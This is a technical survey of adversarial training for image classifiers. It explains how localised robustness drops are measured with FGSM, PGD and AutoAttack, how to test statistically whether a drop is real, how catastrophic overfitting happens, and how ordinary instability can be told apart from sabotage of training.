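# Localised robustness failures in adversarial training and how to tell an attack from ordinary instability

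## Adversarial training and the failures that averages hide

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm alters the inputs to make the current model fail, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Researchers judge the result mostly by the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attack alters them. Because this share is an average over the whole test set, it can stay high while the model loses most of its resistance to one attack, or on one class of inputs. Such a localised drop may be ordinary instability, which is common in deep networks, or it may be caused by someone interfering with the training. Telling the two apart starts with knowing what the training procedure optimises and what its scores measure.

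### The attack inside the training loop

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change too small to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had got right. They called such inputs adversarial examples. A second network with different settings or different training data often misclassified the same example, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

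Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence down as a problem in two layers:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the formula, x is an input, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the output gets further from the label, and E is the average over the data. The alteration δ can change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation searches for the alteration that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep that loss low. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

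For a network of any useful size the inner maximum is out of reach of exact computation, and attacks approximate it. The cheapest approximation treats the loss as a straight line near x. On a straight line the best move is easy to find: push every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel) is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

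> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM needs only one gradient computation per input, which made adversarial training practical. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples aimed at it. A network of the same kind trained on such examples misclassified 17.9% of those aimed at it.

A single-step attack is only as good as the straight-line approximation behind it. Where the loss curves within the budget, one large step can miss the worst point by a long way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α instead, and after each step it moves the input back inside the budget if it has strayed out (the operation Π below):

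> next x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient of L at current x) )

PGD-10 takes ten gradient steps. To see how much this search might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

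The choice of approximation shapes what the model learns. When the same team trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The sudden form of this failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

### Robust accuracy belongs to a named attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a named attack within the budget. The score depends on which attack is used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The network and the budget were the same for all three attacks, but the stronger attacks were better at finding alterations that cause misclassification. Each score under attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of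 inputs for which no such alteration exists within the budget.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes an attack as a search procedure. When the search fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed an alteration that would change the prediction. Gradient masking is a well-known example of the second case, in which the gradients are a poor guide for the attack and the model looks robust when it isn't. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no alteration within the budget changes the prediction, but certificates are often too conservative to cover inputs that are in fact safe.

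Most evaluators settle for running several attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four: two automatic versions of PGD with different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the nearest class boundary; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein combined different attacks because one can fail almost entirely on some classifiers where another works well, and because attacks with similar scores may succeed on different inputs. If two attacks each fail on half the inputs, the share that survives both can be anywhere from zero to 50%. Even so, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes adversarial robustness as often improperly quantified.

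### How a local loss disappears

The overall score on a test set is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) states this identity for a certified robustness score, and it holds for any average over inputs, including robust accuracy. If a group with share w of the test set loses d points, the average falls by w × d. An 18-point loss in one of ten equal-sized classes lowers the average by 1.8 points, while the same loss in one of a hundred lowers it by 0.18. Someone watching the overall curve might overlook the first drop and would almost certainly overlook the second.

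Gains in some classes can also cancel losses in others, leaving the average almost unchanged. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with more definite labels for the hard classes and vaguer labels for the easy ones. Against PGD, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. These gains alone would have raised the average by 1.4 points, but it rose only from 52.12% to 52.36%, so the other eight classes must have lost nearly twelve points between them. This redistribution was meant to help, but the average could have changed just as little if two classes had collapsed and the rest had improved slightly.

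A further difficulty is that the classes are unequal in perfectly healthy models. Zhao and colleagues give these figures for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network:

| Test condition | Average accuracy (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.03 | 63.90 |
| FGSM | 56.71 | 26.70 |
| PGD | 49.34 | 21.00 |
| AutoAttack | 46.44 | 16.80 |

Under each attack, the worst class trails the average by 28 to 30 points, even though nobody had tampered with the training. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots robustness at each epoch for every class, or a sample of classes, on six datasets. The largest gaps between classes reached 40 to 50 points on the intermediate datasets, including CIFAR-10, but only 6 points on MNIST. On ImageNet, a far larger photo dataset, the gap widened during training to 80 points.

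The pattern is also fairly stable across models. Shah and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them, which they take as a sign that the difficulty lies in the data. Their score is a certified bound rather than accuracy under attack, so it supports the point only indirectly. A normal weakness may still be unacceptable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) contains an early warning that averaging is dangerous when the vulnerable class is important, such as "human".

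### What counts as a failure pocket

A diagnosis must distinguish a real change from a permanent weakness, such as that of the cat class. A failure pocket (a descriptive phrase, not an established term) is a combination of attack, group of inputs and training stage in which robust accuracy falls far below its reference level while the average barely changes. The reference level is the accuracy that comparable healthy runs reach against the same attack, on the same group, at the same stage. A class that scores 17% against AutoAttack is therefore not a failure pocket if healthy runs also score about 17% on it, but a class that scores 50% may be one if healthy runs reach 70%.

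A reference level for robust accuracy needs to specify the attack, the group of inputs and the stage of training. The attack matters because robust accuracy has no meaning without one. The group may be a class, or a set of inputs that cuts across classes, such as night-time photographs or images from one supplier. The stage matters because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, worst-class accuracy fluctuates considerably while the average converges. They therefore chose their checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, by the mean of the average and the worst-class score. A reference level from the last checkpoint of one run can thus make normal behaviour in the middle of another run look like a fault.

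A failure confined to one attack suggests different causes from a failure confined to one class. Suppose PGD-10 accuracy falls by 40 points on every class while FGSM accuracy holds. Average PGD-10 accuracy also falls by 40 points, so only someone who monitors FGSM alone or averages over many attacks would miss the loss. The first thing to check is how the attack used in training relates to the attack used in testing. Now suppose FGSM, PGD-10 and AutoAttack all show a loss on "truck" and on no other class. The choice of attack then doesn't explain the loss, and the things to check are specific to trucks, such as their training images, their labels and their similarity to another class. A drop confined to one class under one attack shows up only in a full table of accuracy by class and attack.

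Szegedy and colleagues used the word "pocket" earlier in this literature to describe adversarial examples as low-probability regions that random sampling around an input seldom finds. In their MNIST illustration, a network was still 51% accurate when noise made the digits hardly readable, but far smaller alterations aimed at the network reduced its accuracy to zero. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained how such pockets would arise. They proposed that the class boundary runs close to the data, but that a random push in a space of many dimensions rarely heads straight for it. That dispute concerns the geometry of what a network has learned, whereas a failure pocket is a cell in a table of measurements and can occur whichever side is right.

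### Two kinds of adversary

Adversarial training takes its name from an attacker who alters inputs once the model is in use, and the PGD loop simulates that attacker. Someone who sabotages the training has different powers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by when they happen, with evasion attacks at deployment and poisoning attacks during training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker may control some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the source code, including the random number generator. Backdoors are planted behaviours that appear only when an input carries a particular trigger. They involve both stages, because the attacker has to prepare the model first and present the trigger later.

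The min-max formula shows why protection against the evader does not extend to the saboteur. The evader chooses δ after training has fixed θ, and the inner maximisation accounts for that choice. The saboteur steers training towards a different θ by changing the data over which the expectation E is taken, or the code that computes L and its gradients, and the formula assumes that both are correct.

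At least one company has accused an insider of sabotaging its AI training. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company then sought 8 million yuan in damages, alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because they were unhappy with how resources were allocated. These are one party's allegations, and neither account mentions adversarial training or a localised loss of robustness.

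Saboteurs also differ in whether they remain active after the first attack. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists poisoned training data as a means of persistence, or keeping a foothold for later re-entry. But someone who altered a stored dataset once and then left the company will cause the same failure in every run that reads it, and will do nothing when a defender replaces it. An advanced persistent threat, as NIST defines it, pursues its objective repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defenders' resistance. Such an attacker may corrupt the replacement dataset as well, or leave the data alone and alter the code. A failure that recurs across runs is therefore weak evidence that a saboteur is still active. It would be better evidence if the failure changed form after each countermeasure,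 provided that the countermeasures did not cause the change.

### The explanations to weigh

A failure pocket could come from chance in one run, a harmless cause that recurs across runs, a fault in the data, code or hardware, or deliberate interference.

Results vary by chance with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues repeated one adversarial training run with five seeds. Four runs ended with a test error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%, a difference of six digits in a test set of 10,000. This spread is small, but it was measured on unaltered digits across the whole test set. Robust accuracy on a single class is measured on far fewer images, so chance can affect it more.

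A recurring cause can be unintentional, however badly it affects the model. Training on FGSM examples with too large a budget, for example, will spoil run after run without an attacker. Faults such as a folder of mislabelled images, an error in the code that crops them, or a failing processor also recur. NIST acknowledges that design and implementation flaws cause failures without any attack, but excludes them from its taxonomy. A catalogue of attacks with that scope can help to recognise an attack, but it is little help in ruling out a bug.

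Deliberate interference is hard to separate from the other causes on the list because it can work through any of them. A saboteur can mislabel the folder, introduce the error into the cropping code, raise the training budget or tamper with the random number generator. The mislabelled folder damages the model in the same way whether the annotator was careless or malicious. Experiments on the model can identify the folder as the cause, but finding out who changed it and why requires access logs and version histories.

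Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of whether anyone can tell instability from attack in adversarial training. Much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of unstable training without an attacker, or of poisoning without a comparison to ordinary failure, so applying it to a failure pocket is an inference.

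## Measuring the drop and checking that it is real

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered image again, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was weak. The low score in a suspected failure pocket is therefore usually more trustworthy than the high reference score. If gradient masking inflated one class's robust accuracy to 70% in the reference runs and the new run has no masking, an accurate 50% in the new run will look like a loss of 20 points. So most checks on an attack matter at least as much for the healthy checkpoint as for the suspicious one.

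### From one score to a table

The evaluator starts with a table that has a row for each group of inputs, a column for each attack and a sheet for each checkpoint. Ten classes, four attacks and ten checkpoints give 400 cells. The table also needs a column for accuracy on unaltered images, because a class that the model now misclassifies without any attack has a different problem.

The random parts of each attack should stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and an image may survive an attack from one starting point but not from another. If the evaluator draws new points each time, part of any difference between two checkpoints comes from the draw. Storing a seed for each image and reusing it prevents this. Several fixed starts are better than one, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist of common mistakes,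 reports that at least ten have worked well. It also suggests doubling the number of attack steps. If more images then fail, the original number was too small.

For each image, the evaluator next takes the worst result over all attacks and starts:

> robust accuracy = average over images of [ minimum over attacks of (1 if the prediction is still correct, 0 if not) ]

Reporting accuracy under the single strongest attack gives a higher number than counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with "k-winners-take-all" layers, which keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. Its accuracy ranged from 20.44% to 79.28% against the four attacks in AutoAttack taken separately, but fell to 18.50% when they counted every image that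 at least one attack broke. The separate scores are still worth keeping for diagnosis.

No single attack can substitute for all the others. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones and ran them on seven datasets (*The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, 2022). The best attacks varied with the data, the kind of budget and whether the model had undergone adversarial training.

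Testing at a single budget can also mislead. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one model may be more robust than another at a small ε and less robust at a large one. When they changed the budget, measured as the Euclidean length of the alteration, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They prefer attacks that search for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction, because one search per image gives the accuracy at every budget. For a suspicious cell, the curve of accuracy against budget shows whether the class has become slightly less robust near the chosen ε or vulnerable to much smaller alterations.

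### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack's two versions of PGD adjust their step size automatically. They begin with large steps, halve the step when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of them, APGD-CE, maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. As the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, the gradient of this loss shrinks, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's raw class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction.

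The other version, APGD-DLR, uses a loss that such rescaling cannot affect. If z stands for the raw class scores, the loss is

> DLR = −( z of the correct class − highest z of any other class ) / ( largest z − third-largest z )

The DLR loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves it unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% robust accuracy against APGD-CE and 0% against APGD-DLR.

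FAB, which searches for the nearest class boundary, works on some models with masked gradients, but it broke no images on the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that exposes gradient masking most directly, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores. An attacker who has the gradients also has the outputs, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well as gradient-free ones. If they do worse, the gradients are probably misleading, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this as strong evidence of masking. On the k-winners-take-all network, the best gradient-based attack left 32.34% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack left 8.0% of a 500-image sample correctly classified.

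However, the size of the margin matters. On eight of the nine MNIST networks in the same study, Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of these networks had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack measured 93.97% and the best gradient-based attack 94.88%, so the gradients were slightly misleading on a model that was in fact robust. A win for the gradient-based attacks doesn't rule out gradient masking either, since a gradient-free search is slow and may miss the same images. Some runs of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, pass PGD but fail AutoAttack, so PGD results alone are not enough.

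### When the attack has failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the usual reasons for a failed attack into six automatic checks, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a simple approximation for the faulty component's derivative |
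| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over random alterations |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the attack's total progress | Use more steps or larger ones |
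| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Aim the attack at the complete model |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the alteration | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a few images before the main run, because either fault would make that run useless. Silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure show up in its results. If none of these three appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the budget and tries again on a few images.

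Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not adversarial, is the failure most likely to affect a careful team. Pintor and colleagues found the error that causes it in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries. A library update that fixes the error would lower measured robustness without any change in the model, so the record of each evaluation should include the software version.

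The remedies greatly lowered the scores of defences whose published results were known to be wrong. The score of an ensemble of networks, which its developers had tested with ten PGD steps, fell from 48% to 0% with 100 steps. The k-winners-take-all defence triggered four of the six indicators, and its score fell from 67% to 9%. An ordinary adversarially trained network triggered none and scored 48%. These figures come from 100 images per model. The team also examined six newer robust models, and the attack sometimes failed on every one of them even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They judged those evaluations unreliable but did not show that a better attack would lower the scores. They also warn that a model can pass all six checks and still fall to a stronger attack.

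A more active test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, it trains a new last layer to separate points well inside the perturbation budget from points on its edge, so each edge point is an adversarial example by construction. If the usual attack finds none, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness. Random guessing with the same number of tries shows how hard the task was. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. For a failure pocket, the test is most useful on the affected class at the reference checkpoint, where the high score needs to be checked.

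An attack can also raise the loss without changing the prediction. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this a gradient trap. On an adversarially trained network, some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones did, but the confidence lost by the correct class was spread over several wrong classes, and none of them overtook it. A class's loss under attack may therefore rise without its robust accuracy falling.

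### Steps to failure

The evaluator can also record the step at which PGD first makes the prediction wrong. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ε at 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For each network, Durgule recorded a 20-step attack on 3,000 correctly classified images, with one random start per image. The robust accuracy scores came from separate attacks with three starts.

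The ordinary network typically failed at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, even though their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that you cannot tell how robust a model is from its loss curve, but that the number of steps to failure clearly separates the models.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are to be expected. The 60-point gap was measured at a different budget. The number of steps to failure cannot separate these two networks by much at ε = 0.1 either, since about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survived the whole attack. The only clear separation is between the ordinary network and the other two, which plain accuracy already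 shows. The study also used only one dataset and one small architecture, and did not run AutoAttack.

Recording steps to failure takes almost no extra effort. If many images fail in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably break more images, which would mean the measured accuracy is too high. If images of one class used to survive ten steps and now fail at the first, the class has weakened, even if its final accuracy has barely changed. Both inferences are reasonable, but Durgule's experiments did not test them.

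### How large a drop chance can produce

Robust accuracy on a finite set of images is an estimate. If the true value is p and the cell contains n images, the standard error is

> √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 30% robust accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points for a class in the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images, and 4.6 points for a class in the CIFAR-100 test set, which has 100. A score based on 100 images can easily be eight or nine points off.

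Searching a large table makes false alarms almost certain. If nothing is wrong and the evaluator tests 400 cells at the 5% level, about 20 will look suspicious by chance. These false alarms tend to cluster, because the same difficult images appear under every attack and at every checkpoint. Four low cells in one row are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 400 cells, each one has to pass at 0.0125%. The table gives the fall below a known reference level of 30% that would count as significant:

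| Images in the cell | Standard error (points) | Fall needed if testing one cell | Fall needed if testing 400 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 16.8 |

The correction is still valid when cells are related, but stricter than necessary. On a class with 100 images, the corrected test would usually miss a real loss of ten points.

Retesting a suspicious cell on new images is a better way to check whether its drop is real. The evaluator splits the test set before looking at any results, searches one half freely, and retests only the suspicious cells on the other half. If there are five such cells, the evaluator corrects for five tests instead of 400. With that correction and 500 images per class in the second half, a fall of about 4.8 points from 30% is significant. The retest also estimates the size of the drop more fairly. The lowest of 400 cells are partly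 low by chance, so the first measurement tends to exaggerate their drops. The second half must contain no images that the team used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same images is sharper still. Suppose robust accuracy on a class of 1,000 images falls from 30% to 26%. If the two scores came from different images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, and a fall of 4 points would be only two standard errors. On the same images, most results will not change. Say that 60 images go from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct. If the checkpoints were equally robust, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

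> (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) = 4.5 standard errors

That exceeds even the threshold of about 3.7 for 400 tests. Keeping the random starts fixed helps, because new starts would add changes unrelated to the model. These calculations account only for the choice of test images, not for variation between training runs.

### Failing groups that no label marks

A table of per-class results can miss a failure in a group that has no label of its own, such as trucks photographed at night. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen amount and whose members have enough in common to make the group interpretable. Searching for error slices requires data outside the training set, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly.

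Many methods represent each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and cluster the embeddings together with the model's errors. To find a failure pocket, the evaluator could use errors under a fixed attack, which would extend the published work on ordinary errors.

The resulting groups can be hard to use. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, note that two well-known methods, Domino and FACTS, return regions of the embedding space rather than concepts a person would recognise. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that, without a description of the group, developers do not know what new data to collect. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters only the misclassified images and attaches keywords to each group. It recovered known failing groups more accurately than competing methods, but it works only on networks that predict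 named concepts first and derive the class from them. Success on the standard benchmarks may also not generalise, since Zhang et al. describe these benchmarks as built mostly around simplified spurious correlations.

Multiple testing is also a worse problem when an algorithm draws its own groups than in a table of classes. Such an algorithm can collect 100 misclassified images and report a group with 0% accuracy. The evaluator therefore has to settle on the rule that defines the group before applying it to new images, and then count the correct predictions as well as the errors.

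### Class scores without an attack

The GF-Score of Shah and colleagues can be computed without running an attack. For each correctly classified image, it subtracts the model's confidence in the runner-up class from its confidence in the correct class, then multiplies the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. A misclassified image scores zero, and the class score is the average over the images in that class. Shah and colleagues present the result as a certified lower bound on the Euclidean length of the change to an image needed to alter its prediction. The score takes one pass through the network per image, so it is practical to compute at every checkpoint.

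To cover ten classes at once, Shah and colleagues divide the 5% error allowance among the classes, as in the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images per class, this widens the statistical margin from ±0.054 for a single class to ±0.069. In seven of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, the weakest class scored less than 0.069, which is too low to distinguish from zero.

The claim that the score is "certified" is also doubtful. The calculation includes a temperature, a setting that rescales the model's confidence. For one ImageNet model, changing the temperature raised the overall score from 0.545 to 0.800, but the distance to the nearest misclassification stayed the same because rescaling doesn't change any predictions. At an extreme temperature, every correctly classified image would score close to 1.25, even one right beside a class boundary. The score therefore cannot be a valid lower bound at every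 temperature, and Shah and colleagues choose theirs by how well the scores rank models by accuracy on unaltered images.

The GF-Score is safer as a screening tool. With the temperature fixed, a fall in one class's score between checkpoints is a reason to run the attacks on that class. A steady score is weaker evidence that the class is still robust, because the score measures confidence on unaltered images and may not reflect a failure confined to one attack.

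## Sudden collapse when training uses a single-step attack

A network can lose almost all its resistance to PGD within one epoch (one pass through the training data) without anyone interfering. This is catastrophic overfitting, the best-documented accidental failure that resembles sabotage, and it mostly affects training with a single-step attack. *SORA* (2026) describes PGD accuracy falling to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM climbs rapidly.

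### Discovery and early explanations

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found and named the collapse in *Fast is better than free*, while looking for a form of adversarial training that needed less compute. They used CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, on the pixel scale of 0 to 255 that applies to every budget below. A network trained with plain FGSM scored 85.18% on unaltered images and 0.00% against 50-step PGD. When each training attack began at a random point inside the budget, the scores were 85.32% and 44.01%, so the failure could not be detected from accuracy on unaltered images.

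Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training attacks. FGSM always uses the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may learn to resist only the extreme ones. In support, they observed that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to settle on intermediate values.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, refuted this explanation within months. When they trained with PGD-10 but forced every alteration to the extremes, robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD-10. They argued instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average alteration, and FGSM's straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with no random start and a step of 7 instead of 8 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

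In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) presented evidence against that explanation. They added random noise of up to twice the budget and did not clip the result back. Their alterations were larger on average than those of the random-start method, but training stayed stable at budgets where the random start failed. The size of the alteration therefore can't be the deciding factor.

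Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss was no longer nearly linear, so a single large step no longer produced a damaging perturbation. Over the same epoch, accuracy against the multi-step attack PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. In a tiny network with four filters, a single filter was responsible, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

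Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, explain the failing step by the concentration of the gradient. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so it pushes an irrelevant pixel as hard as a decisive one. For a gradient g with d values, the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step satisfies

> cos(angle) = ( sum of the sizes of g's values ) / ( √d × Euclidean length of g )

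The cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is 1 when all the gradient's values are equally large. It falls to 0.018 when one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image carries the whole gradient, and FGSM then moves almost at right angles to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the gradient became sharply more concentrated when collapse began.

A collapsed network loses almost all the features that several classes share, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that attacks on a collapsed ResNet-18 acted mainly through a few internal channels, which were the same for different images. They could prevent the collapse by adding a term to the training loss that suppressed the effect on these channels, or cause it with a term that enlarged the effect. *Unveiling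 the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) places the collapse and backdoors in one framework.

These explanations are hard to rank. Straighter gradients, stronger noise, a less extreme training step and quieter channels have each prevented the collapse in some settings, so a remedy's success does not show that the explanation behind it is better than the others.

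### The collapse at close range

Most of this work measured the network once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured it much more often. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8, using 49,000 images for training and 1,000 for validation. Measured once per epoch, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive epochs, while the network still resisted FGSM.

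Pan then repeated the training and saved a checkpoint every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Each checkpoint held the current weights and the weight average (EMA), which at every batch keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds. The current weights changed as follows between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one:

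| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The weight-averaged model's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. In another run with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

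An evaluator who repeats the comparison needs to recompute the batch normalisation statistics before testing the averaged weights. The network uses these running statistics to rescale its internal signals, and the stored values do not fit the averaged weights. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, the weight average performs no better than guessing, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it had collapsed too.

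### Drift along a flat path

To find out why training did not correct the fault, Pan drew a straight line from the weight average w̄ to the current weights w:

> w(a) = w̄ + a · (w − w̄), with a running from 0 to 1

Pan recomputed the training attack at points along twelve lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six later lines, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, and the fall steepened somewhere between a = 0.6 and a = 0.8. The training loss was no better at the collapsed end of the line.

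Gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the training loss. Along any direction v, the expected movement in one step is

> − learning rate × slope of the training loss along v

If the loss is flat along v, this expected movement is close to zero, so training doesn't push the weights in either direction along it. The weights still drift randomly because each batch gives a slightly different gradient and the differences add up. PGD accuracy may fall sharply during this drift, but training doesn't correct the fall because PGD accuracy is not part of the training loss. Once FGSM stops finding damaging alterations, the network is in effect training on unaltered images, which is consistent with its rising accuracy on them.

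*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes an older experiment that is consistent with this account. A network was trained using FGSM without a random start, and training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and was robust at the end. A few batches of PGD make the loss depend on multi-step robustness again, which would let gradient descent restore that robustness.

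The weight average can stay robust for two reasons. It changes slowly, so 100 batches after the collapse, the new weights make up just under 5% of it. Also, if the drift is random, movements in opposite directions partly cancel. Slowness explains the first few epochs, since the average has a memory of about 2,000 batches, or five epochs, but it is a less convincing explanation over a whole run. Pan examined the published training curves of eleven other collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, and in seven of them the average remained robust until training ended. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did.

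### Where the drift account fails

Pan's account is weakest for plain FGSM, the method on which Pan measured the flat path. When Pan tried to rescue a collapsed run by resetting the weights to their average, AutoAttack accuracy reached only 38.34%, about the same as keeping the best early checkpoint. Pan's explanation is that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, so the average drifts too. But a persistent bias is a steady push, and under the flat-path argument there should be almost none. Both could be true if there were a slope too slight to show up in the loss but always in the same direction. In that case, random noise would not be the main cause.

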